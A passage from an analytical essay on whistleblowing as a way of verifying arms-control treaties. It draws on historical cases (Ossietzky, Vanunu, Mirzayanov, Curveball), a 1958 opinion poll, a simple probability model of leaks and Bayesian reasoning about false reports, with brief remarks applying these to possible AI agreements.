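In earlier cases, including some about Versailles, the judges had ruled that a fact could be a state secret even if it was unlawful. They found that the article endangered Germany because foreign intelligence services could send agents and foreign armies could adjust their plans. They added that the claim that Germany was violating the treaty could easily have unwelcome diplomatic consequences. On this reasoning, being caught cheating counts as harm to national security, so any report of a violation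 would be harmful. The court also held that nobody had a right to publicly denounce their own state's breaches of international law. It said that citizens owed their country loyalty and could seek to have the law obeyed only through the proper domestic bodies.

Some lawyers objected at the time, among them Gustav Radbruch, a former justice minister. The last step is especially weak here, because parliament was a proper domestic body and minutes of its budget committee from February 1928 already contained part of the story. Yet a year later both units were still operating and, if the article was right, the ministry was dodging Krüger's questions. German law was also oddly lenient towards the violation itself. As Ossietzky's daughter later pointed out, regulations of 1926 made building military aircraft or giving military flying lessons a crime punishable by at most three months in prison,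 a sixth of Ossietzky's sentence for writing about such things.

Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and came out under a Christmas amnesty after 227 days. The Nazis arrested him again in February 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment by the Gestapo.

Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, asked the courts to reopen his case in 1990. A Berlin court refused, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected her appeal in December 1992. German law allowed a retrial on new facts or evidence, but not merely because the original judges had misapplied the law. The court therefore could not consider whether exposing a treaty violation should have been a crime. It also noted that no statute allowed it to rehabilitate Ossietzky, although parliament had passed one for victims of East German injustice only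 five weeks earlier. In November 1993, a Social Democratic bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Wiederaufnahmerechts* (Meyer, de With and colleagues, 1993), proposed adding errors of law to the grounds for a retrial.

That left Ossietzky's daughter to argue about facts. She said the French army had already known what the article disclosed, so it had not been secret. The BGH judges replied that it wasn't enough for foreign governments to have known about German rearmament in general. She had to show that they had known the particular details for which the court had convicted her father. Her historians could cite only one French intelligence report from the right month, dated six days after the article, and the French archive would not open its files. One of the historians concluded that the article had added some details to what the Allies knew. The judges held this against her, since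 it meant that secrets had reached a foreign government. Evidence that the article had helped other countries check on Germany therefore made it harder to clear Ossietzky for publishing it.

Rotblat meant his reporting clause to end this situation, and the Ossietzky case is a good argument for spelling out a right to report. The Reichsgericht convicted Ossietzky even though the Weimar constitution made the generally recognised rules of international law binding in Germany. His daughter argued that these included the rule that states must keep their treaties. Judges who regard loyalty as a higher duty can get around a general commitment to international law far more easily than a statute that says citizens may report.

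Even so, the clause might not have protected Ossietzky, because he had published an article in a magazine instead of reporting to an international authority. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany in 1927, so they no longer had an office in Berlin where he could have reported.

### Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu started work at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex in 1976 and secretly photographed it before he left in October 1985, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. In September 1986 he gave the pictures and his own account to the *Sunday Times* in London. Two nuclear experts, Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor, spent weeks checking them. The newspaper concluded that Israel was producing tritium, enriching uranium and separating enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington and London already knew much of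 this, but the public had not known how large the programme was.

An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to travel to Rome, where officers of Mossad, the Israeli foreign intelligence service, drugged and kidnapped him on 30 September. The *Sunday Times* published his story on 5 October, while he was on a cargo ship to Israel. The Israeli government took about a month to admit that it was holding him. Vanunu wrote on his palm that he "was hijacked in Rome" and pressed it against the window of a police van for the press to see.

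After a secret trial, an Israeli court sentenced Vanunu in March 1988 to 18 years for treason, espionage and collecting information to harm state security. He served the whole term, 11 years of it in solitary confinement. Barnaby, who had interviewed him for the newspaper, thought Vanunu believed that Israelis and the wider world had a right to know about the programme. Amnesty International (2016) quotes Barnaby as saying that Vanunu "seemed to be acting ideologically".

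Israel continued to restrict Mordechai Vanunu after he completed his sentence. Amnesty International (2010) reports that Israel's attorney general had advised that it would be illegal to keep detaining him without trial. The authorities therefore released him in April 2004 under a military order that they have kept renewing. It barred him from leaving Israel, entering foreign embassies or talking to foreigners, including journalists. Human Rights Watch (2004) said the planned restrictions violated basic principles of due process. In May 2010 he went back to prison for meeting foreigners, including his Norwegian girlfriend. Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reports that he was first given community service but refused to do it because he feared being assaulted.

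Israeli judges have accepted the government's reasons for the restrictions. Bob's *High Court* reports a ruling that the state had met its standard of proof but should review the case regularly and rigorously. In December 2019 the Supreme Court rejected another appeal because it thought Vanunu would almost certainly publish more if he were free to leave. His information was then more than 30 years old. An old secret can still matter, for instance if it helps somebody copy a design, but the court's reasoning gives no obvious point at which the restrictions should end. In July 2024 Vanunu wrote that the authorities had renewed every restriction for another year, and according to Hall he still could not leave in September 2026.

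Norway, Sweden and Ireland refused Vanunu asylum because their rules did not let anyone apply from abroad. His case shows why the asylum that Clark and Sohn proposed would have to be available before the informant leaves home.

Vanunu's case is a weak example of societal verification because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could not have accused Israel of violating it, and Israeli law would have been the same even if every member of the treaty had adopted Rotblat's clause. Anyone who wants to protect people like Vanunu has to argue that the public's right to know outweighs a lawful secret, which is much harder than arguing for the reporting of violations.

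### Mirzayanov

In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a secret Moscow laboratory that developed chemical weapons, and Lev Fyodorov, another chemist, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia was still working on a new class of nerve agent, Novichok. Waller (2016), in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, originally written in late 1993, reports that the scientists who spoke out had first tried to work quietly within the system. They could not go over the heads of their superiors in the laboratories and security services to reach elected leaders. Complaining to the top would not have helped much either, because General Kuntsevich, who headed the committee for getting rid of Russia's chemical weapons, had run the army's programme to develop them. Yeltsin also put him in charge of winding up the biological programme.

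No treaty then in force prohibited Russia from developing chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using them in war. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, four months after the article, and it had still not taken effect when the case against Mirzayanov ended in March 1994. The Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* says he accused Russia's leaders of violating that convention, which no one had yet signed. *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow* (Higgins, 1994) says, more accurately, that such research would not break any international agreement but would contradict public pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

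There is one possible exception. In 1989 Moscow and Washington agreed to exchange information about their chemical weapons. Waller writes that each side had to provide detailed lists of the compounds it was developing, and that by December 1993 Kuntsevich's office had not sent the Americans any. If Waller describes the agreement correctly, Russia was allowed to develop the compounds but had to tell the United States about them, and Mirzayanov disclosed something his government was already obliged to give the Americans.

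The Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's work inside Russia, arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and held him for 11 days. The charge was disclosing state secrets, which carried two to five years in prison according to The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets*. He denied having revealed any formulas. In March 1993 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a decree to make Mirzayanov's disclosures a crime retroactively. The decree was secret, so people could not have known what it prohibited.

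The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, although the US State Department had asked several times for international observers to attend (The Christian Science Monitor, *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*). Mirzayanov called it a farce and refused to take part, and the authorities jailed him again until 22 February. On 11 March prosecutors closed the case, saying he had committed no offence. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) gives some of the likely reasons: the American government had protested, human rights groups had taken up the case, and the foreign minister said that Yeltsin was eager for the case to end. Mirzayanov told Higgins that he was lucky because he had "a lot of publicity".

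The laboratory dismissed Mirzayanov after the article appeared. He sued the laboratory, the prosecutors and the security service for 40 million roubles and won. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* described the case as a possible precedent for other victims of official abuse, but its later article *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reported that a higher court had reversed the decision. By 1995 his old institute was suing him, and he told Times Higher Education that no organisation in Russia defended scientists in his position. He later moved to the United States.

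Several of his supporters had less publicity and more to lose. Waller describes three of them:

- Vladimir Uglev, one of the weapon's designers, came forward in early 1993, after Russia had signed the convention. He hoped that his immunity as a local councillor would protect him. He lost his job, and the Security Ministry opened a criminal investigation.
- Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer, believed that a 1982 test of protective clothing had poisoned him. The army expelled him and took away his pension after he won a council seat and criticised the chemical weapons establishment. He was also a councillor, and managers at the military laboratory where he had worked called a meeting of its scientists to demand that the council lift his immunity. His accusers claimed that everyone had voted against him, while his supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had taken his side.
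- Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist, fell ill after an accident during a test of the new agent. The authorities let him retire on a disability pension as long as he kept quiet. He did so for five years, spoke out in late 1992 and died the following July.

Russian officials called Petrenko a fabricator and also accused him of revealing secrets, charges that are hard to reconcile. Joshua Lederberg, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, similarly argued that if Russia continued to prosecute Mirzayanov, the rest of the world would have to conclude that the weapon existed. This is a reasonable inference, but a prosecution suggests only that the reported facts are true, not that they violate a treaty. Israel confirmed much of Vanunu's story by convicting him, but it had not broken a treaty.

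Waller proposed that the United States, which was paying for much of Russia's chemical disarmament, should make its money conditional on the scientists' safety and treat any prosecution as a sign of a continuing cover-up. Szilard had similarly suggested that arresting an informant should itself count as a violation. American pressure seems to have helped Mirzayanov more than it helped disarmament. The American ambassador deplored the prosecution but said he was confident that international groups could monitor what Russia was doing. Novichok agents still existed in 2018, at least 25 years after their exposure, when somebody used one to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

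### Routes and costs

Hussein Kamel talked to UN inspectors in Jordan. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days.

| Person | Whom they told | Legal position | Personal cost | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ossietzky | The public, through his own magazine | Convicted; courts refused a retrial in 1991 and 1992 | 227 days in prison, then Nazi custody | None known; Germany kept rearming |
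| Vanunu | A foreign newspaper | Convicted of treason and espionage | 18 years in prison and restrictions ever since | None known |
| Mirzayanov | Russian and American newspapers | Prosecutors dropped the charges | Two spells in jail and the loss of his job | No clear effect |
| Chang | The American government | Out of reach abroad | Exile | The United States made Taiwan end it |
| Pasechnik | The British government | Out of reach abroad | Exile | Foreign experts visited four sites; some work continued |
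| Kamel | UN inspectors and others, from Jordan | Out of reach until he went home | Exile, then death | Iraq made a much fuller admission |

Going to a foreign government worked best in these cases, both for the informant's safety and for stopping the programme. This is partly because governments can apply pressure. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, so an American president who knew about a secret reactor programme could insist that it end. Newspapers have no such power, and neither Germany nor Israel had to give anything up when the story came out. But this comparison overstates the advantage of going to a foreign government, because Chang and Pasechnik were senior managers with detailed knowledge and Ossietzky was a journalist. The press was also better at informing the public. *Sunday Times* readers learned in a week what officials had kept from them for years, whereas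 the British and American governments kept Pasechnik's story secret.

The law in all three press cases gave insiders less reason to choose a newspaper over a foreign power. If a state punishes talking to a newspaper as severely as selling secrets to a foreign power, an insider who has decided to talk may as well approach the foreign power, which can at least offer a new home. Governments that treat reporting as espionage may therefore cause more espionage.

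None of the six people inside a state's programme reported a violation to an international authority and then lived safely at home. Kamel came closest, but he fled before reporting. But half of the six had no suitable authority to report to: the Allied inspectors had left Germany, the IAEA had no treaty with Israel to enforce at Dimona, and the inspectorate for chemical weapons did not yet exist in 1992. Their fate is evidence of what happens without the institutions Rotblat wanted, but it can't settle whether those institutions would have protected anyone.

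Successful cases would also be difficult to recognise. An engineer who told an inspectorate where to look without being suspected would have good reason to stay silent afterwards, and so would the inspectorate. The famous cases are known largely because a government punished somebody, so prison is probably less common among all who report violations than in those cases, but the loss of a career may not be. The case against Mirzayanov was weak, foreign governments supported him and the president wanted the matter closed, yet he still lost his job and his compensation. An AI company can also dismiss its own staff without needing a prosecutor.

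Confidential reporting also has a drawback, because a person who reports in secret gives up the publicity and foreign protests that helped to get Mirzayanov out of jail. If the government finds out, the inspectors may be the only outsiders who know why an engineer has disappeared. A confidential system would need something like Szilard's six-monthly check-ins, and an inspectorate willing to protest publicly when someone misses one.

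## How likely is it that someone inside a secret project reports it?

Few people would willingly share Vanunu's fate, but Melman wrote in 1958, as Bansak recounts, that "one leak" from anyone who had helped to prepare a secret stockpile would be enough to frustrate its use. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the violation, how long they have to keep quiet and how ready each of them is to speak. Melman's only direct evidence of people's readiness to speak was an opinion poll.

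### The 1958 poll

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed the poll and reported it in Melman's book. In March 1958 George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* did the same in Japan. The interviewers asked three questions:

- Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made regular inspections to ensure that no nation was making nuclear bombs or missiles?
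- Would you favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them?
- If you knew that someone in this country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's office here?

| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
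| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

In the United States, support rose from each question to the next, although Evan had expected it to fall because each asked more of people. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report a violation tended to say that people should obey the law. Many of them apparently had the law in mind rather than loyalty to mankind, which favours Bohn's and Rotblat's plan to make reporting a legal duty. Evan also questioned 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, and 59 per cent said they would report a violation. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report violations.

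Scientists and engineers in the poll were more willing than other respondents to report a violation, but the difference may partly reflect nationality. Of the 51 scientists and engineers, 84 per cent said they would report one, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat considered this difference significant and called them the key group for citizen reporting. However, Evan pooled the six countries for the comparison, and the other respondents included nearly a thousand Britons, only half of whom said they would report. If most of the 51 were Americans, they were hardly more willing than other Americans.

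Evan's tables contradict two other claims by Rotblat, that the samples matched each country's population by age and sex and that men and women gave the same answers. Only 61 of the 250 Indians were women, and 44 per cent of them said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of the men. In Japan, 43 per cent of the sample were college graduates. Nobody polled the Soviet Union or its allies, where Melman thought such answers would be much harder to interpret.

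### From saying to doing

Melman argued that even if only half of the people who favoured inspection by the people acted on it, the support would still be massive. Evan was more cautious, because opinions predict behaviour best when people hold them strongly, and few respondents could have given much thought to such an unfamiliar proposal. But he expected a treaty to help, because public opinion tends to move in favour of a law after it passes.

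The wording of the third question probably raised the numbers too. It asked about "someone" in the country, which could mean a criminal gang, whereas an insider would have to report an employer, close colleagues or the government. The interviewers also mentioned no punishment.

People behave less bravely when facing someone in authority. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request of 149 participants. Of these, 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and only about 9 per cent reported the misconduct. Unlike a weapons engineer, the participants were not risking their careers or freedom, but the request was presumably much less serious than building a forbidden weapon.

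Research on whistleblowing in ordinary workplaces also finds a gap between what people say they would do and what they do. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* cites a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, who found that the usual predictors of whistleblowing were more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of 150 people from many professions, who expected features of the organisation to matter much more than they did. They also consistently failed to predict how much concern for others and loyalty mattered, and a question about an unnamed "someone" leaves loyalty out.

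### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how much willingness a reporting system needs. Suppose that N people know about a project that lasts t years, and that each of them has a chance p of reporting it in any given year. Each person stays silent for a year with a chance of 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent throughout is (1 − p) raised to the power Nt, which is very close to exp(−Npt) when p is small. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

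1 − exp(−Npt)

N times t is the number of person-years. In this model a planner who halves the staff but takes twice as long gains nothing.

The value of p is hard to estimate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three real secrets to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. Edward Snowden revealed the internet surveillance of the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials had left black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin could have cured them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that.

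| Secret | People counted | Years | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used his lowest estimate of p to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. For the same reason, he counted the whole staff of the NSA, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, p would be 30 times higher. But he could use only secrets that had come out, which pushes the estimate up because secrets that nobody ever revealed would have a lower p. He acknowledged both problems, and nobody can say which has the larger effect.

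Other scientists soon found an error in the paper. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) described it in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. When the number of conspirators shrank, the equations allowed the chance that the secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equations five weeks after the paper was published. The error does not affect calculations with a constant number of people, like those below.

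Martin Robbins, another reader in the same discussion, made the more damaging objection that nobody can derive a general value of p from three cases when one result is more than 50 times larger than the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Robbins is right that the number is unreliable, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the lowest value without improving it. The model is still useful for working out how high p would have to be for reporting to work.

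### Large projects and small ones

Biopreparat had operated for about 16 years when Pasechnik defected, and estimates of its staff range from several thousand to tens of thousands. If it had 30,000 staff, each with a 4.09 in a million chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report in that time was about 86 per cent.

This agrees with what happened, but it is weaker support for the model than it looks. Grimes also assumed 30,000 people for the NSA, so the calculation only takes a secret with an even chance of lasting six years and extends the period to 16. With 5,000 staff, the chance of exposure falls to 28 per cent. It falls much further if only people with official clearance count. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance, and the same proportion of 30,000 would be about 210 people.

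The next table gives results for Grimes's lowest and highest estimates. It includes the secret force of 200 large missiles, which Melman estimated would take 40,000 person-years of labour. It also includes a hypothetical project of 200 people over two years, which may be closer in size to a team that could secretly break an AI agreement.

| Project | Person-years | Chance of a report, lowest p | Chance of a report, highest p |
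|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, 30,000 staff | 480,000 | 86% | Over 99% |
| Biopreparat, cleared staff only | 3,360 | 1.4% | 56% |
| Melman's missile force | 40,000 | 15% | Over 99% |
| 200 people for two years | 400 | 0.16% | 9% |

A leak could be fatal to a project, but with the lowest p, Melman's missile builders would probably have kept their secret. Even a 15 per cent chance of a leak may be too high an estimate for that value of p, because his total included the labour that went into raw materials and electricity, and a steelworker would seldom know where the steel was going.

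For the project of 200 people to have a 90 per cent chance of producing a report within two years, p would have to be nearly 0.6 per cent a year, about 1,400 times the lowest estimate. That would mean an average of 2.3 reports over the two years, so slightly more than one employee in a hundred would have to speak up. In Bocchiaro's laboratory, about one participant in eleven did. One in a hundred is conceivable if all 200 people understand what they are doing and have a safe place to report it. The people who exposed the weapons programmes in this history seldom had either.

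### What the model leaves out

People do not decide independently, because they share a boss, a security service and often a belief that the work is right. Suppose there is an even chance that Biopreparat's 30,000 staff are all too loyal or too frightened to report, and an even chance that each is twice as likely to report as before. Each person's average probability of reporting, p, stays the same, but the chance of at least one report drops from 86 to 49 per cent. Adding thousands of workers does little to raise the chance of a report if the same thing keeps them all quiet.

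Melman found an extreme example in the secret arms production of the Haganah, the underground Jewish army in Palestine under British rule. It ran workshops, some with a hundred or more workers, and became expert at hiding them over about twenty years. The British could stop traffic and search houses under curfew, yet they found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. Former organisers told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent among them. They might not have known about a skilled one, but the small share of arms found suggests that informants were rare or unhelpful.

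Colleagues also influence one another directly. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that the prospect of social approval or disapproval could make people more or less likely to report. One person's example may also encourage others, as when several Russian chemists spoke out after Mirzayanov. Later reports like these help corroborate the first but don't make anyone more likely to come forward first.

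N should include only people who understand enough to recognise a violation. Managers can keep N small by giving each worker only a fragment of the job. Melman noted that the Manhattan Project had done this extensively and that ordinary companies do it too, so workers may not find it suspicious. He suggested that governments give inspectors a list of every place where confidential work went on, whatever the reason for the secrecy. Inspectors could then ask about secrecy at an unlisted place, even if the workers there did not know what they were making.

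The value of p also depends on what a person expects to happen next. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if leaving it costs little and pays well, a term that *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies to Snowden. On that account he leaked because the rewards turned out to exceed the high costs. This is nearly circular, since the only sign of the greater reward is that he leaked. The idea is more useful in advance, because a treaty's authors can change some of the costs and rewards:

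- **Law:** *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecommunications workers in Pakistan, found that people who expected retaliation were more likely to stay silent, while more serious wrongdoing made them readier to speak. A law against reprisals could therefore raise p, if staff believed that somebody would enforce it.
- **Reward:** Butler and colleagues found that money made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken people's other motives. This supports Szilard's million dollars against Rotblat's preference for conscience, although their experiment cannot settle his worry about false reports to an international inspectorate.
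- **A trusted receiving body:** A review of research on whistleblowing, *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, reports that people were more willing to speak when they expected the organisation to act. They were less willing if they expected their careers to suffer.

The Pakistani survey and the review's findings concern intentions, so they probably show the direction of each effect better than its size. None of these studies can show that better rules would raise p by a factor of 1,400.

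Finally, the model assumes that one report is enough, but it was not enough even in cases the model is based on. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI from 1992 to 1997, which they ignored. Others had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study before Buxtun got it stopped. The formula gives only the chance that somebody speaks, which is higher than the chance that anyone listens and acts.

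### Deterrence

A planner who fears a leak may decide not to start a secret project, so the risk of being reported can prevent violations even if no one makes a report. Melman expected some deterrence of this kind. Rotblat thought it would be strongest for nuclear weapons, because a government would need many specialists and would risk punishment long before it had a usable bomb.

The risk a planner will accept depends on the penalty. A government that would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of exposure. With the lowest p, a project reaches that chance after about 55,000 person-years of secret work, which is enough for Melman's missiles. If a reporting system makes p ten times higher, the project reaches it after about 5,500 person-years, and the missile force is no longer worth the risk.

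The invented project of 200 people uses only 400 person-years, so p would have to rise about 136 times to deter it. A 90 per cent chance of a report would require an increase about ten times as large. A reporting system can therefore deter some projects that it would probably fail to expose. It deters much less if exposure would do the government little harm. When Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat, the first consequence for Moscow was a private protest. A government that expects nothing worse may go ahead even if it is fairly sure that somebody will report it.

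A government may also respond by keeping the project small and choosing staff for their loyalty. The 1958 poll sampled the general public, but a planner can leave out anyone who seems likely to answer yes to the third question. An AI developer might need even fewer people if AI agents did some of the work. The risk of being reported may therefore lead governments to commit small violations instead of large ones. This matters more for biological weapons than for missiles, since eight Iraqis with one fermenter were enough to make botulinum toxin.

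Melman tested his own system by asking three teams of civilians to plan ways around it. The teams found that producing complex weapons secretly would be very difficult, even with ingenious methods. One team thought it more promising to hide weapons before inspections were fully in place, and Melman agreed. The same team described weapons that as few as six men could operate. Melman replied that six men could not wage a military campaign without help from part of the population. That is true of a war of conquest, but six men might be enough for a government that wanted only to threaten a city.

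Nobody can count the projects that fear of a leak prevented, because they leave no records of secret work. The Soviet leadership planned to destroy its biological weapons when it expected foreign inspections, so a government may respond to the prospect of discovery. But Soviet leaders were worried about inspectors then, and the risk that one of their own scientists would talk had not stopped them from building Biopreparat.

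## How can a true report be told from a false one?

A system that makes people more willing to report violations will also receive more false reports. Some informants will be mistaken, some will want a reward and some will hope to harm their government. In the early 2000s an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, and his story became part of the American case for invading the country.

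### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi was seeking asylum in Germany when the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, questioned him. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told the BND that he had led a team that equipped lorries to brew germ weapons, and named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them. The BND passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

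The BND would not let the Americans question Janabi themselves, but it let one official meet him in May 2000. Janabi claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident, so the official looked for signs of exposure to a germ agent or vaccination against one. The results were inconclusive. But Janabi had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had told the Americans that he spoke none.

In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route the lorries supposedly took at one site, Djerf al Naddaf. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that it believed much of Janabi's story but found some of his behaviour typical of a fabricator. According to a CIA division chief, a BND representative told him privately that autumn that Janabi might be making things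 up, and added that the BND would deny this in public.

In December a CIA officer argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on Janabi. She had noticed that he was more cooperative while he still needed help to settle in Germany. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council drawings of the mobile laboratories and described an accident that he said had killed 12 people. Janabi, known as Curveball, was the main source for both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

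The supporting evidence was much weaker than it looked. Three other informants had each supplied a single report about mobile facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts kept using it. Another retracted his story after the invasion. The CIA also claimed in a memorandum that American contractors had replicated Janabi's design and that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that nobody appeared to have built even a mock-up.

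After the invasion, investigators spoke to Janabi's former supervisors and learned that he had been fired in 1995, the year he said the project began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

President Bush had by then appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to examine what had gone wrong. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's conclusion that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. The commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had never tried to establish whether Curveball was reliable, because it thought that was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story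 was consistent and technically possible. Some CIA officers doubted him, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about those doubts.

The CIA suspected that Janabi had lied to get asylum. RFE/RL reported that in 2011 he told *The Guardian* he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. According to DefenceTalk, he also said that the BND had confronted him with a denial from his former boss and kept taking him seriously even after he retracted his story. Because he has admitted lying, these claims need confirmation too. Whichever motive mattered more, Clark and Sohn's plan to offer informants asylum would have attracted people like Janabi as well as honest witnesses in danger.

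### What one report is worth

Even a fairly reliable reporting system can produce more false alarms than true ones if few states cheat. Suppose that 1 state in 50 is cheating, that a violation produces a report 60 per cent of the time, and that an innocent state is the subject of a false report 5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make the reasoning easier to follow. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a reported state is cheating is:

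(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

The table applies the same numbers to 1,000 imaginary states.

| | Cheating | Innocent | Chance that such a state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| States with a report | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| States with two independent reports | About 7 | About 2 | 75% |

After one report, cheating is ten times more likely than it seemed before, but four out of five reported states are still innocent. One report justifies an inspection if a needless inspection does less than about a quarter as much harm as catching a real violation does good. It is a poor basis for sanctions, because even after two reports, a quarter of the states punished would have done nothing wrong.

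The second report raises the probability this much only if it is independent. If there is an even chance that the second informant is repeating the first, two reports raise the probability to about 27 per cent instead of 75. Informants may belong to the same exile group, or may have read the same newspaper or heard the same rumour at work. The American estimate of October 2002 cited several sources for Iraq's mobile laboratories, but almost all the detail came from Janabi.

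The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. With the same error rates, someone who already thought there was an even chance that Iraq had a germ weapons programme would be 92 per cent sure after one report. The commission blamed the failure above all on such assumptions. The assumptions had some basis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and admitted the full extent of its earlier programme only after Hussein Kamel fled. But people with a strong suspicion can easily accept a weak source, which then seems to confirm what they suspected.

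An inspection that finds nothing should lower the probability again. If inspectors would find evidence of four in five violations, a clean inspection reduces a 20 per cent chance of cheating to about 5 per cent. The CIA instead told a senior policymaker that UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories showed how well Iraq had hidden them. Concealment can explain a failed search, but if failed searches never lowered the probability of cheating, no inspection could clear an innocent state.

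UN and IAEA inspectors carried out 750 inspections at 550 Iraqi sites between November 2002 and mid-March 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The IAEA (2003) published a statement on 28 February that records a biological team's visit to Djerf al Naddaf. The United States had already presented Janabi's story to the Security Council as fact.

### Filtering reports

Rotblat thought the authority should ignore anonymous reports, investigate the person making a report before acting on it, and perhaps punish deliberate falsehood. He admitted that the problem needed more study.

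Suppose that refusing anonymous reports cuts the chance of a false report from 5 to 1 per cent. Suppose it also cuts the chance of a report about a real violation from 60 to 20 per cent, because most insiders dare not sign their names. Each report then has a 29 per cent chance of being true instead of 20, but the authority hears about only 4 of the 20 cheating states instead of about 12. If inspections cost little, the rule does more harm than good. It would not have stopped Janabi's false reports either, since the BND knew who he was.

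A better rule would let informants give their names to the authority in confidence, and would accept an anonymous report if it contained something inspectors could check, such as a location or an order for equipment. Outsiders cannot vet an informant they are not allowed to meet, so an authority that keeps a name confidential must vet the person properly itself. The Americans wrongly assumed that somebody had done this with Janabi.

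Checking the informant would have worked best against Curveball, whose employment and travel records disproved much of his story. But it takes time and can be dangerous, because the government may learn who has talked from a telephone call to a former employer. Curveball still had family in Iraq, and a CIA message warned that the regime would kill them if it identified him.

Punishment may deter hoaxers, but it may also frighten honest people who are unsure of what they saw. Many insiders know only part of a project, so some will be wrong in good faith. The penalty should therefore apply only to lies. Russian officials called Petrenko a fabricator, which shows why the accused government should not decide what counts as a lie.

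Szilard's returnable reward gives the accused government some reason to allow an inspection, because the government gets its deposit back only by proving the report wrong. But a million dollars is trivial to a state hiding nuclear weapons, and such a state could clear out a building and claim its refund. An innocent government might struggle to prove that no bomb exists anywhere on its territory. The scheme would also need Rotblat's penalty, because it does little to discourage liars, who would lose only money they had never earned and might still get to leave the country.

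### Challenge inspections

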